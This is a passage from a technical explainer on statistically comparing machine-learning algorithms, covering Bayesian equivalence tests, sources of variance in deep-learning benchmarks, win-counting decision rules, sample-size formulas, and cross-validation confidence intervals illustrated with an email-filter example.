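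They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, which gave 540 comparisons. The corrected t-test found 199 significant differences, and the Bayesian test confirmed 142 of them as larger than 1 point. Of the 341 nonsignificant comparisons, the Bayesian test classified 74 as practically equivalent, a conclusion that an ordinary significance test cannot support. But 40 of those 74 came from one pair, a decision-tree algorithm and a slightly modified version of it. For the other nine pairs, it classified only 12% of the nonsignificant comparisons as practically equivalent.

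More splits do little to raise the probability of practical equivalence, because the posterior cannot become narrower than the same minimum that limits the corrected test. If A and B had equal average error rates over ten email splits, with the same standard deviation of 1 point, that probability would be only 87%. Reaching 95% would take more than 150 splits, and even an unlimited number would raise it only slightly higher.

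### Objections to the margin and the prior

The choice of margin can change the verdict. On *anneal*, the probability that AODE's lead exceeds the margin is 99.5% for a margin of half a point, 79% for 1.5 points and 46% for 2 points. Benavoli and colleagues consider 1 point reasonable for classification and say that other fields may need a different value. A fixed margin is doubtful even within classification. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% falls within the 1-point margin but halves the number of mistakes, which could matter a great deal to the users of a junk filter. The researcher should at least choose the margin before seeing the results.

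A cutoff at 95% also makes the verdict depend on the splits again. Another ten passes on *anneal* could easily move the probability from 95.4% to 94% and change the verdict from "better" to "no decision". Reporting the probability itself avoids this, because two researchers who report 95% and 94% don't really disagree.

The flat prior makes a difference of 30 points as plausible as one of half a point, which few people who have compared similar algorithms would accept. A researcher who expected differences of about 1 point in either direction could instead use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimated lead on *anneal* would then shrink from 1.94 to about 1.5 points, and the probability that it exceeds 1 point would fall from 95% to about 84%. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Comparison of Classifiers Through Bayesian Hierarchical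 Modelling*, reduce the dependence on a personal guess by analysing all the datasets together, which pulls the estimates for individual datasets towards each other.

Neither prior accounts for uncertainty about ρ, which the test treats as known. If the true correlation on *anneal* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.81 points, and the probability of a lead above 1 point would be 88% even with the flat prior.

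## Five deep-learning benchmarks and the variance of their scores

Dietterich, Nadeau and Bengio, and Bouckaert tested their methods on decision trees and other algorithms that take little time to train. A deep neural network can take hours or days to train, so deep-learning researchers usually keep one fixed split into training and test data and repeat only the training, with new random initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues used about eight years of GPU time to measure how much variation this practice leaves out.

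### Two hundred runs for each source of randomness

They chose five tasks that differ in the kind of data and the size of the network.

| Task | What the network predicts | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | which of ten classes a small photograph belongs to | VGG11, an image classifier | accuracy |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | BERT, a pretrained language model | accuracy |
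| RTE | whether one piece of text implies another | BERT | accuracy |
| PascalVOC | which object each pixel of an image belongs to | ResNet18, pretrained on photographs | overlap with the true outlines |
| MHC | how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule | a network with one hidden layer | area under the curve |

For each source of randomness, they trained the network 200 times, varying only that source. The sources were the sample of data (by out-of-bootstrap sampling), the initial weights, the order of the training examples, dropout and random changes to the training data. They also did 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure the numerical noise from the hardware and software. On PascalVOC, they could never make two runs identical.

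Hyperparameter search needed a separate experiment because each search trains the network many times. The experiment compared random search, grid search with slightly shifted end points, and Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. Each method ran 20 times on each task, with up to 200 trials per search.

Resampling the data caused the largest variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Averaged over the three search methods, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the initial weights. Longer searches probably would not have made the results more stable, since in most cases the spread stopped changing before 50 trials. The variances from the separate sources don't add up to the total, because the sources interact.

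Other studies have found some of the same results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times and also found that initial weights and data order contributed similar amounts of variance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained software agents on three independent batches of data with eight seeds each, in three settings. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, while the batch accounted for 16% to 22% in the two easier settings and 48% in the hardest. Three batches are too few to estimate the batch's share precisely.

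The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed of each fine-tuning run set some of the initial weights and the order of the data, while the test questions stayed the same. The variance between runs was about twice that expected from the limited number of test questions, so a researcher who fine-tunes language models can't assume that the seed is a minor source of variance.

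### Test-set noise and the binomial model

Resampling changes both the training part and the test part, so the experiment does not directly show which contributes more to the spread in scores. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the observed spread with a simple binomial model of the test part alone. The model assumes that mistakes are independent, so an error rate of p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n₂), as in the example of 200 test emails.

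The CIFAR10 runs used 10,000 test images, the SST-2 runs about 900 sentences and the RTE runs fewer than 300 pairs of texts. With error rates of, say, 10%, 5% and one third, the formula gives standard deviations of about 0.3, 0.7 and 3 percentage points. The observed spread was close to the model's prediction on all three tasks, so most of the variance from resampling seems to come from the limited number of test examples, and comparatively little from changing the training set.

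Scores on small benchmarks such as RTE are noisy. RTE scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, so with one run of each algorithm, the gap must be about 7 points to be significant in a one-sided z-test.

The binomial model describes scores on test sets that change from run to run. When all runs share one test set, the model can overestimate the variation, because retrained networks tend to fail on the same examples. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that the binomial variance exceeded the observed variance between runs in a public collection of up to a thousand networks trained on CIFAR10 with different seeds.

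Even the variation on a shared test set can exaggerate how much the networks differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated that the variance of the expected risk between fully trained networks was about 20 times smaller than the variance of their test scores. The standard deviation of the expected risk was 0.033 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 points in the test scores. Two such networks get different borderline examples wrong but would do almost equally well on new data, so picking the seed with the best test score would improve performance on new data very little. With shorter training the real differences appeared to be larger, which may partly explain why fine-tuning is more sensitive to the seed.

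### One hyperparameter search or a hundred

Bouthillier and colleagues use the term "ideal estimator" for an experiment that repeats the hyperparameter search in every run. For each of k splits, the experiment resamples every source of randomness, runs a search of T trials on the training data, trains the network with the chosen values and tests it. The mean of the k scores has variance σ²/k around the dataset target.

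The biased estimator reduces computation by searching for hyperparameters once and using them for all k runs. With k = 100 and T = 200, the number of training runs falls from about 20,000 to 300.

To see what the saving costs, write each score as

dataset target + shared part + fresh part.

The random variation in a score has a shared part, which comes from everything the k runs have in common, such as a single choice of hyperparameters, and a fresh part, which comes from everything drawn anew for each run. If these parts have variances S and F, a single score has variance σ² = S + F. Averaging k scores divides only F by k, so the mean has variance S + F/k. This is Nadeau and Bengio's formula for correlated scores with ρ = S/σ², except that the scores here share hyperparameters or a seed instead of a dataset.

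Suppose that a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point and that a quarter of its variance comes from the shared choices. The standard error of the mean is 0.57 points with ten runs and 0.51 with a hundred. However many runs share these choices, it can't fall below 0.5, the standard error from four ideal runs. As with overlapping splits, the scatter of the scores doesn't include the shared part, so a researcher who divides the standard deviation of a hundred scores by √100 gets 0.09 points, nearly six times too small.

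Bouthillier and colleagues write this formula with a variance "conditional" on the fixed choices ξ, which is confusing. If ξ never changed, the remaining randomness would be independent from run to run and ρ would be zero. The correlation exists only across many repetitions of the whole experiment, each with its own fixed choices. They measured it by repeating the low-compute experiment 20 times with different values of ξ.

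The formula also explains why adding more sources of randomness makes the mean more stable, a result they call counterintuitive. Whether a source is shared or fresh determines only whether it contributes to S or to F. It doesn't change σ², the variance of a single run over all possible choices. Randomizing the split in every run moves its contribution from S to F, so the k scores scatter more, but their mean varies less from one experiment to the next.

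The study compared the ideal version with three that need less compute, using up to 100 runs. For each of these three, the table shows how many runs of the ideal version give the same standard error as that version reaches once further runs no longer reduce it.

| Drawn afresh in each run | Worth in ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | about 2 on the best task (RTE) |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
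| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The first row describes what many deep-learning papers do. If initialization causes a third of the variance of a score, the runs share the other two thirds, and averaging even an unlimited number of them reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.5 ideal runs would. The 100 in the last row comes from the MHC task, where the choice of hyperparameters caused little variance.

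Eve and colleagues later compared the first two approaches on simulated regression data, training each algorithm 20 times on a single split and once on each of 20 different splits. Using different splits made the standard deviation of the test noise 1.7 to 2.0 times smaller for all five algorithms. Ridge regression has no internal randomness, so its 20 runs on a single split were identical.

A shared test set can also limit precision in reinforcement learning. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory to one without, in a family of small grid-world games. All runs used the same 64 test maps. The choice of maps alone caused more than 5 points of uncertainty in the memory-free network's score on new maps, so that score could not be estimated to within 5 points with any number of seeds. Estimating the gap between the two networks to within 5 points would take 178 seeds for new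 maps, compared with 21 for these 64.

### What the factor of 51 compares

A hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours and a hundred of the faster runs took 21, hence the paper's often-quoted 51-fold reduction in running time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats the figure and concludes that researchers should randomize seeds, data order, task order and splits, and use the same draws for both systems.

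The factor of 51 compares equal numbers of runs, not equal precision. An ideal run takes 10.7 hours, so two take about 21 hours, the same as the single-search version. On the task where the single-search version with everything else randomized is only as precise as two ideal runs, it saves no time. On MHC, where it is as precise as a hundred, it saves a factor of 51. These comparisons are approximate because Bouthillier and colleagues do not break the hours down by task. Their advice to randomize everything except the search is still sound for anyone who can run only one search, because it takes no more computing time than varying the initial weights alone and was no worse on any of the five tasks.

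Tuning the hyperparameters only once has another weakness. The search uses the training part of one split, but later splits are drawn from the whole dataset, so some of their test examples have already influenced the hyperparameters. This breaks Eve and colleagues' condition that the search use only training data. The effect is probably small with two to four hyperparameters, as in most of these tasks. The measured bias was about the same for all the versions that tune once, and they differed almost entirely in variance.

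The benefit of repeating the hyperparameter search on every split depends on the algorithm. Eve and colleagues measured the value of 20 splits by how many times as large a single test set would have to be to give equally little test noise. For a small neural network, the factor was 6.8 with fixed hyperparameters and 14.2 with a new grid search on every split. For extremely randomized trees, a variant of the random forest, it was 4.3 and 3.8. The grid search chose almost the same settings for the trees on every split, so the predictors stayed similar and kept making the same mistakes.

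### Three ways to decide

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion under three decision rules:

- Compare one run of each algorithm.
- Compare the means of 50 runs, and call A better if it leads by more than a fixed threshold of 1.9952σ. They chose this value to match the average improvement in published results.
- Estimate the probability that A beats B in one run, written P(A > B), and test whether it is high enough.

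For the third rule, the researcher runs both algorithms on the same k splits and counts the share of splits on which A scores better. A bootstrap over the splits gives a confidence interval for this share. The result is "significant" if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, and "meaningful" if the upper end is above a threshold γ. The rule requires both. The recommended value is γ = 0.75.

In the simulation, a false positive means concluding that A is better when the two algorithms are equally good or B is better. A false negative means failing to conclude that A is better when the true P(A > B) is at least 0.75.

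| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Means of 50 runs, fixed threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 splits | about 5% | about 30% |

The figures in the last row are for the estimator that needs less compute. With the ideal estimator, the third rule performed almost as well as an oracle given the true variances.

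The single-run result can be reproduced if that rule uses the same threshold. The difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2σ, or 1.41σ. If A and B are equally good, A's score exceeds B's by more than 1.9952σ 8% of the time. If P(A > B) is 0.75 and the scores are normal, A's true lead is 0.95σ, and a single comparison fails to detect it 77% of the time.

Averaging 50 runs makes the rule more likely to miss true leads below the threshold, because the threshold stays the same. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.2σ, which puts the threshold about ten standard errors from zero. The observed difference almost never exceeds it when the algorithms are equally good, or even when A has a true lead of 0.95σ. A must lead by 1.9952σ, which corresponds to P(A > B) = 0.92, for the rule to detect the difference half the time. More runs would further increase the chance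 of missing smaller leads.

A z-test on the same 50 runs has a threshold of 0.33σ and would detect a lead of 0.95σ more than 99% of the time, so the 90% false negative rate is not a reason to avoid comparing means. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the problem and that a t-test would adjust it, but they left the t-test out of their simulation. Their results show only that counting wins is better than using a badly chosen threshold. When scores are normally distributed, counting wins is not better than a t-test.

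The case for P(A > B) is that it measures something a user may care about and ignores leads too small to matter, whereas a t-test makes any lead significant with enough runs. But the "meaningful" condition is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that the data do not rule out 0.75. With 50 splits it has no effect, because A needs about 33 wins for a significant result, and the upper end of the interval is then already above 0.75. The condition begins to exclude results only with more than about 60 splits. A researcher who wants evidence that P(A > B) exceeds 0.75 should require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.75.

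The 5% false positive rate for the estimator that runs only one hyperparameter search per algorithm also looks too low for some tasks. One algorithm's search will often be luckier than the other's, and this luck affects all 50 splits. If scores are normally distributed and the experiment is as precise as ten ideal runs, two equally good algorithms would pass the test in roughly 15% of experiments. If it is only as precise as two ideal runs, they would pass in about a third. Bouthillier and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the nominal rate. The reported rate may be lower because it includes cases in which B is slightly better.

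All these error rates concern the dataset target. The simulation draws each algorithm's scores from a normal distribution with a fixed mean. Normality is a reasonable assumption, since the scores on four of the five tasks were very close to normal and those on SST-2 were roughly symmetrical. In the simulation, the ideal estimator's variance, σ²/k, goes to zero as k grows, but for the population target it can't fall below a minimum set by the size of the dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues prefer the bootstrap to cross-validation because overlapping data make cross-validation underestimate the variance. Out-of-bootstrap splits of one dataset overlap too, so their scheme doesn't remove the problem.

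### Pairing changes the probability of outperforming

P(A > B) also depends on how the researcher pairs the runs, even when the algorithms and their mean scores stay the same. In the invented record of ten email splits, A makes fewer mistakes than B on nine splits and ties on the tenth, so the estimate is 0.9. If we ignore the pairing and compare each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten, A wins 70% of the comparisons, counting ties as half.

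For normal scores with equal standard deviations, a true lead of Δ gives

P(A > B) = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 − r)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between A's and B's scores on the same split. At r = 0, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of 0.95σ. At r = 0.8 it corresponds to only 0.43σ. One value of γ for the whole field would therefore demand a larger lead from two unrelated algorithms than from two variants of the same one. In an appendix, Bouthillier and colleagues convert γ into a lead of Φ⁻¹(γ)σ, or 0.67σ at 0.75. That is right only if σ is the standard deviation of the difference and not of each algorithm's score.

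### Noether's formula and the 29 runs

To find out how many runs their test needs, Bouthillier and colleagues use a formula that Noether published in 1987 for the Mann-Whitney test:

N ≥ ((z_α + z_β) / (√6 × (γ − ½)))².

They recommend a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 95%, higher than the usual 80%. Both multipliers are then 1.645. At γ = 0.75 the numerator is 3.29 and the denominator is 2.449 × 0.25, or 0.612. The ratio is 5.37 and its square is 28.9, so the researcher needs 29 runs.

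That means 29 runs of each algorithm. *A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Test for Latent Variables* gives the formula for the total number of observations, replacing the 6 with 12 times the product of the two groups' shares. For two equal groups, this gives 57.7, or 58 runs in all.

The formula applies to two independent groups, in which the test compares every score of A with every score of B. With 29 runs each, that makes 841 comparisons. The procedure that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counts wins on 29 pairs, which is a sign test and uses less of the information. The R function documented in *Power calculation for sign test* implements another of Noether's formulas, which for a one-sided test comes to

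N = ((z_α + z_β) / (2 × (γ − ½)))².

At γ = 0.75, this gives 44 pairs for 95% power. With 29 pairs, the power is about 85%. With the usual 95% confidence interval, which leaves only 2.5% on each side, 95% power requires 52 pairs.

The next table compares the two formulas with the z-test at a 5% false positive rate and 95% power. The z-test column assumes normally distributed scores and unpaired runs.

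| P(A > B) to detect | True lead if unpaired | Runs per algorithm, Mann-Whitney | Pairs, counting wins | Runs per algorithm, z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18σ | 722 | 1,083 | 686 |
| 0.6 | 0.36σ | 181 | 271 | 169 |
| 0.7 | 0.74σ | 46 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.95σ | 29 | 44 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 1.19σ | 21 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.81σ | 12 | 17 | 7 |

Counting wins always takes the most runs because it ignores the size of each win, but one extreme score can't determine the result.

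Noether's formula for the Mann-Whitney test is an approximation. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test*, point out that it uses the test statistic's variance when the two groups have the same distribution. The variance can be very different when the groups differ, so a study planned with the formula may have too much or too little power. This matters least when the probability that one algorithm outscores the other is near 0.5, and more when it is 0.9.

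Showing that two algorithms perform about equally well requires a different calculation. Knopov and Shvai started from an earlier study of Knopov's, in which two training methods had average AUROCs within 0.006 of each other after two runs each. Claiming equivalence within 0.01 requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.01 and +0.01. With that study's variance, two runs per method would meet this requirement only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 12 runs per method, even if the two methods are exactly equal.

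These 12 runs support a claim about one particular test set. Knopov and Shvai show that if the test set happens to suit one method better, the resulting error doesn't shrink with more runs or appear in the variance between them. This error belongs to the shared part S in the formula for the low-compute estimator.

### The size of published improvements

The 1.9952σ figure comes from results listed on Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best published score on each benchmark. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the improvements between successive records with the σ of their own experiments and found that a typical improvement was of the same order as the noise. Some records were clearly above the previous one, but others were not significantly better.

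The table shows what a one-sided test at the 5% level requires with very few runs of each algorithm, in units of σ.

| Runs per algorithm | Critical difference, σ known | Critical difference, σ estimated | Minimum detectable difference at 80% power, σ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | – | 3.52 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.92 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.74 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.76 |

An observed lead of 1.995σ is not significant with one run of each algorithm. It is significant with two runs of each if σ is known from other experiments, or with three if σ has to be estimated from the same runs. Detecting a true lead of this size with 80% power takes four runs of each, even when σ is known.

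Going by these numbers, published improvements look fairly easy to verify. The recommended 29 runs are for detecting a lead about half as large as the average published improvement. Bouthillier and colleagues describe γ = 0.75 as representative of published improvements, but for unpaired normal scores the average improvement corresponds to γ = 0.92, for which Noether's formula requires 11 runs.

The true improvements are probably smaller than the published ones, though. A new algorithm is added to the record only if it scores higher than the last, so lucky runs are more likely to appear there than unlucky ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows how much luck can matter. It compares variants of a tool for finding interpretable features inside neural networks, each trained with three seeds. On nine of the metrics, a different variant ranked first with each seed. If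 the true average lead is only σ, half the published figure, reaching 80% power takes 13 runs of each algorithm instead of four.

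## Confidence intervals from the losses of single examples

Most of the tests so far reduce each split to a single score, so ten splits give ten numbers, however large the dataset. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, instead use the loss on every example. The researcher runs K-fold cross-validation once with both algorithms. Each of the n examples is in exactly one test fold, so this gives n differences in loss, and their mean and standard deviation give a normal confidence interval. The interval needs no training runs beyond the K that cross-validation already requires for each algorithm.

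### The interval for 1,000 emails

Let dᵢ be B's loss on example i minus A's loss on it, with both predictors trained on the folds that don't contain example i. If d̄ is the mean of the n differences, their variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²,

and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is

d̄ ± 1.96 × σ̂/√n.

Suppose that in ten-fold cross-validation on the 1,000 emails the two algorithms disagree about as often as they did on the first split:

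| | B's trees wrong | B's trees right |
|---|---|---|
| A's networks wrong | 115 | 35 |
| A's networks right | 55 | 795 |

The difference dᵢ is 1 for 55 emails, −1 for 35 and 0 for the other 910. Its mean is 0.02 and its variance is 0.09 − 0.02², or 0.0896. The standard error is 0.299/√1,000, or 0.95 percentage points. The interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so A's lead is just significant. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is almost the same calculation as McNemar's test on the pooled table.

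The formula for the standard error does not include the number of folds, and five or twenty folds would also give 1,000 differences. Bayle and colleagues tried the extreme case, leave-one-out, with ridge regression, where an algebraic shortcut avoids refitting the model n times. The intervals were nearly identical to those from ten folds. Narrowing them takes more examples. With 1,000 emails, the critical difference in a one-sided test is 1.6 points, and the minimum detectable difference at 80% power is 2.4 points. Detecting a true lead of 1 point with the same power takes about 5,600 emails.

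Under Nadeau and Bengio's fixed-loss assumption, σ²/n is also the floor for the corrected resampled t-test, and the new interval gets there with ten training runs. (The corrected test gave a smaller standard error for the invented ten-split record, 0.59 points, but only because those ten differences vary less than 90 disagreements per 1,000 emails would normally make them.)

### Stability and the central limit theorem

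The n differences are not independent, because emails in the same fold share a pair of predictors, and emails in different folds are used to train each other's predictors. Bates and colleagues use almost exactly this formula as their example of a "naïve" interval. Bayle and colleagues add a theorem about when the formula is right, and for which target.

R̂ is the cross-validation mean, here d̄, and R is the average lead that the K pairs of trained predictors would have on fresh examples. By the central limit theorem for cross-validation, √n(R̂ − R)/σ approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows, provided a stability condition holds. The proof shows that R̂ − R is nearly equal to an average of n independent terms, one per example. The term for an email is the difference in loss on that email, averaged over all training sets of the same size, minus the mean of this quantity over all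 emails. Each term has variance σ², and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to their average.

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of its predictor. To make this exact, let h(z, D) be the loss on example z after training on D, or the difference in loss when comparing two algorithms. Let h′(z, D) be the same quantity minus its average over fresh examples, and let D′ be D with one example replaced. The loss stability is

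γ = E[(h′(Z, D) − h′(Z, D′))²],

where Z is a fresh example. A small γ means a stable algorithm. The theorem requires that

nγ/σ² → 0.

Subtracting the average removes any change that affects all emails equally. Such a change moves R̂ and R by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. The factor n is there because each of the roughly n training examples contributes a small disturbance.

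Many algorithms satisfy the condition when assessed alone. For stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, γ is known to be of order 1/n² under standard assumptions, so nγ shrinks like 1/n while σ² usually stays constant. Stability results also exist for nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and ensembles. But the theorem is about the limit of large n, and it doesn't give the number of examples needed. Other intervals have a guarantee at every sample size, but when Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression on standardized flight data, even its narrowest version was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own.

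### An interval for the K trained models

R describes the ten networks and ten trees from one run of cross-validation. R is defined over fresh test emails, so its interval allows for an unlucky selection of test examples, which an interval for the dataset target does not. But R treats the ten training sets as fixed. If these 1,000 emails are unusually good training material for the network, the ten networks are better than A's networks usually are, and the interval can correctly cover a lead that another 1,000 emails would not reproduce. A second researcher who divides the same emails into different folds trains different predictors, and so estimates a slightly different R.

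For the population target, Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved a separate theorem. Around that target, the variance of the cross-validation mean is approximately

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2c)/n.

The first term, σ₁², is the variance of a trained predictor's loss from one test example to another. The second, σ₂², is the variance of the predictor's expected risk from one training set to another, multiplied by the size of the training set. The term c is the covariance between an example's own loss and its effect on the predictors it helps to train. The interval from single losses estimates only σ₁².

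That is enough for a model with a fixed number of parameters that is trained and tested on the same loss, such as least-squares regression tested on squared error, because σ₂² and c vanish in large samples. The parameters end up near the minimum of the expected risk, where small errors in them barely change that risk. This does not hold if training adds a penalty term, or if a classifier is trained on a smooth loss but tested by counting its mistakes, as most classifiers are.

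In one simulation, Austern and Zhou used two-fold cross-validation with linear discriminant analysis, which here assigns an example to the class with the nearer mean. In one setting, n times the variance of the estimated error rate was 1.13 with 160 examples and 0.33 with several thousand. A 0-or-1 loss has a variance of at most 0.25, so the interval from single losses would use a standard error too small by a factor of at least 2.1 with 160 examples and at least about 1.15 with several thousand.

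The covariance also determines how much cross-validation reduces the variance compared with a single split. If the folds were independent, two-fold cross-validation would halve the variance. For ridge regression, where c is negative, it reduced the variance by a factor of 3.4 in large samples. For discriminant analysis, the factor was 1.6 or 2.4, depending on the data.

Austern and Zhou also give an estimator of the full variance. It runs cross-validation on half the data, then replaces one example at a time with one from the other half and reruns cross-validation after each replacement. With 1,000 emails and ten folds, this takes roughly 5,000 training runs per algorithm, so it is practical mainly for models that have a shortcut for retraining, such as ridge regression. Their 95% intervals for ridge regression covered the population target in 93% of simulations with 20 examples and about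 95% with 100 or more. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves the theorem for the population target under simpler conditions but uses the same variance estimate.

In small samples, the interval from single losses can fail badly. Bates and colleagues applied it to logistic regression with 1,000 variables and a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals that should have missed the population target 10% of the time missed it 30% of the time with 90 examples and 22% with 200. For least-squares regression with 20 variables, coverage was poor below about 400 examples. In a regression simulation with 100 examples, they also found that the cross-validation estimate was closer to the population target than to the average error of the K trained models. The theorem uses that average error as its target because it makes the mathematics tractable,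 not because cross-validation estimates it best.

To address this, Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the mean loss on the fold set aside. Subtracting the variance of that mean from the squared difference estimates the error of cross-validation itself. In the logistic example, the method lowered the miss rates to 14% and 10%. It needed about 200 repetitions to give stable results, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) attempts to reduce this computation for one family of models. Bates and colleagues designed the method for the error of one fitted model and did not test it on differences between two algorithms.

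### Tests on particle collisions and flight delays

Bayle and colleagues compared their method with five older ones on two large datasets. The task on Higgs, a dataset of particle collisions with 28 variables, was to classify each collision, and the task on FlightDelays was to predict how late a flight would arrive. On each dataset they compared a random forest, a small neural network and a penalized linear model (logistic regression for the collisions, ridge regression for the delays). They drew 500 smaller datasets at each of eight sizes from 700 to 11,000 examples. They measured the true performance of the trained predictors by testing them on five million further collisions or on the complete flight data.

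Every method except the uncorrected t-test over repeated splits gave 95% intervals for single algorithms that covered their targets about 95% of the time, even with 700 examples. The new intervals were the narrowest on all six tasks. In the one-sided tests for a difference between two algorithms, false positive rates stayed below 5% except where very few datasets were available to estimate them, and the new test consistently had the most power.

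Calculating each test's typical critical difference for the 1,000 emails shows why. The calculation uses a one-sided 5% level and assumes that every email has a fixed loss and that the algorithms disagree on 90 of them.

| Test | Training runs per algorithm | Critical difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Single losses, 10-fold | 10 | 1.6 |
| t-test on fold means, 10-fold | 10 | 1.7 |
| Corrected resampled t-test, ten 90/10 splits | 10 | 2.4 |
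| 5×2cv | 10 | 2.7 |
| Hold-out test, one 90/10 split | 1 | 4.9 |

The hold-out test uses only 100 of the emails for testing. The 5×2cv test has a single half-split in its numerator. Ten random 90/10 splits leave about a third of the emails untested, and the corrected test also loses precision because it estimates the noise from only ten scores. The gain over the ordinary t-test on fold means is small and comes entirely from replacing the t multiplier for ten scores with the normal one.

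The experiment is less favourable to the new test than it looks, for two reasons. Bayle and colleagues judged every method by the average performance of the predictors it had trained. Nadeau and Bengio built the corrected t-test for the population target, so its intervals are wider partly because they support a broader claim, which the experiment did not assess. The check on false positives was also lenient, because it counted every dataset on which the supposedly better algorithm was in fact no better, including those on which it was much worse and a false positive was very unlikely. Even the uncorrected t-test over repeated splits passed this check, although its confidence intervals failed in the same study.

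The settings were also unusually stable. Each tree in the random forests had only one question, and the networks had a very strong penalty on large weights. Bayle and colleagues also compared the algorithms on the flight data using the software's default settings, with trees up to six questions deep and a penalty a million times weaker. The false positive rate of every test except the hold-out test then rose above 5%, but the intervals for each algorithm alone were still good.

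### Two stable algorithms with an unstable difference

*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026; first posted in 2025) explains how this can happen. The condition nγ/σ² → 0 compares instability (γ) with noise (σ²). For a single algorithm, σ² normally stays constant as the dataset grows, because some examples are always harder to predict than others. Two algorithms that learn nearly the same predictor have nearly the same loss on every example, so the σ² of their difference shrinks towards zero. The condition then fails unless the γ of the difference shrinks even faster, which is not guaranteed.

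They prove this for soft-thresholding, a simple relative of the lasso. With n₁ training examples and a penalty of λ, it fits a least-squares regression, moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/n₁, and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. In their simulations, the outcome depends on only four of ten variables, with coefficients 3, 1, −5 and 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. They compare penalties of √n₁ and √n₁ + 1.

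Both versions keep the four real coefficients, whose values differ by 1/n₁ between the versions. The difference in loss on a test example is therefore of order 1/n₁, and its variance is about 1,600/n₁².

The trouble comes from the six useless coefficients, whose least-squares estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 10/√n₁. The cutoff, 1/√n₁, is well inside that range. Replacing one training example shifts an estimate by an amount of order 1/n₁, which carries it across the cutoff with probability of order 1/√n₁. Crossing the cutoff adds or removes a coefficient and changes the gap between the two versions by up to 1/n₁. The mean squared change is therefore of order (1/n₁²) × (1/√n₁).

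| | One version alone | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | about 20,000 | about 1,600/n₁² |
| γ | about 800,000/n₁² | at least of order 1/n₁^2.5 |
| n₁γ/σ² | about 40/n₁ | at least of order √n₁ |

The ratio in the last row has to approach zero as the dataset grows. It does for a single version, but it increases for the difference, so a larger dataset makes the problem worse.

The simulations used ten folds, datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples and 50,000 repetitions. For one version alone, the standardized error of the cross-validation mean followed the standard normal distribution. For the difference between the two versions, the standardized error still looked normal, but its spread was too large and did not settle to 1 even with 100,000 examples. The estimated variance was too small, so the intervals covered the true difference much less often than they should. The same result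 held for the lasso, both in a theorem and in simulations that chose the penalty by inner cross-validation.

The differences in this example are tiny. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.0014, while the mean squared error of either version is about 100. Nobody would choose between the two penalties because of a difference this small, and a margin of practical equivalence would class the two versions as equivalent. The result is more useful as a warning against treating a significant difference between two variants of one algorithm as an improvement.

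Some comparisons between similar algorithms are stable. Two ridge regressions with slightly different penalties gave a stable difference, because ridge regression shrinks coefficients smoothly and never sets them to zero. Soft-thresholding was also stable when all ten true coefficients were nonzero, but a single zero coefficient is enough to make the comparison unstable. When two algorithms converge to clearly different predictors, as a network and a tree may do, σ² stays constant and ordinary stability of the difference is enough. The flight-delay experiment shows that two quite different algorithms can still fail the stability test at default settings. Bayle, Janson and Mackey make no claim about algorithms other than the two they analysed, and leave open whether an unstable comparison always gives a wrong interval.

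They advise researchers to verify relative stability before testing a difference, but no general, easily checked condition for it exists yet. As a fallback, they suggest computing a 97.5% interval for each algorithm separately, then subtracting each end of one interval from the opposite end of the other. The resulting interval covers the difference at least 95% of the time in large samples if both separate intervals are valid, but it loses everything gained by pairing. For the 1,000 emails, it would put A's lead between −3.2 and 7.2 points, whereas the paired interval ran from 0.1 to 3.9.

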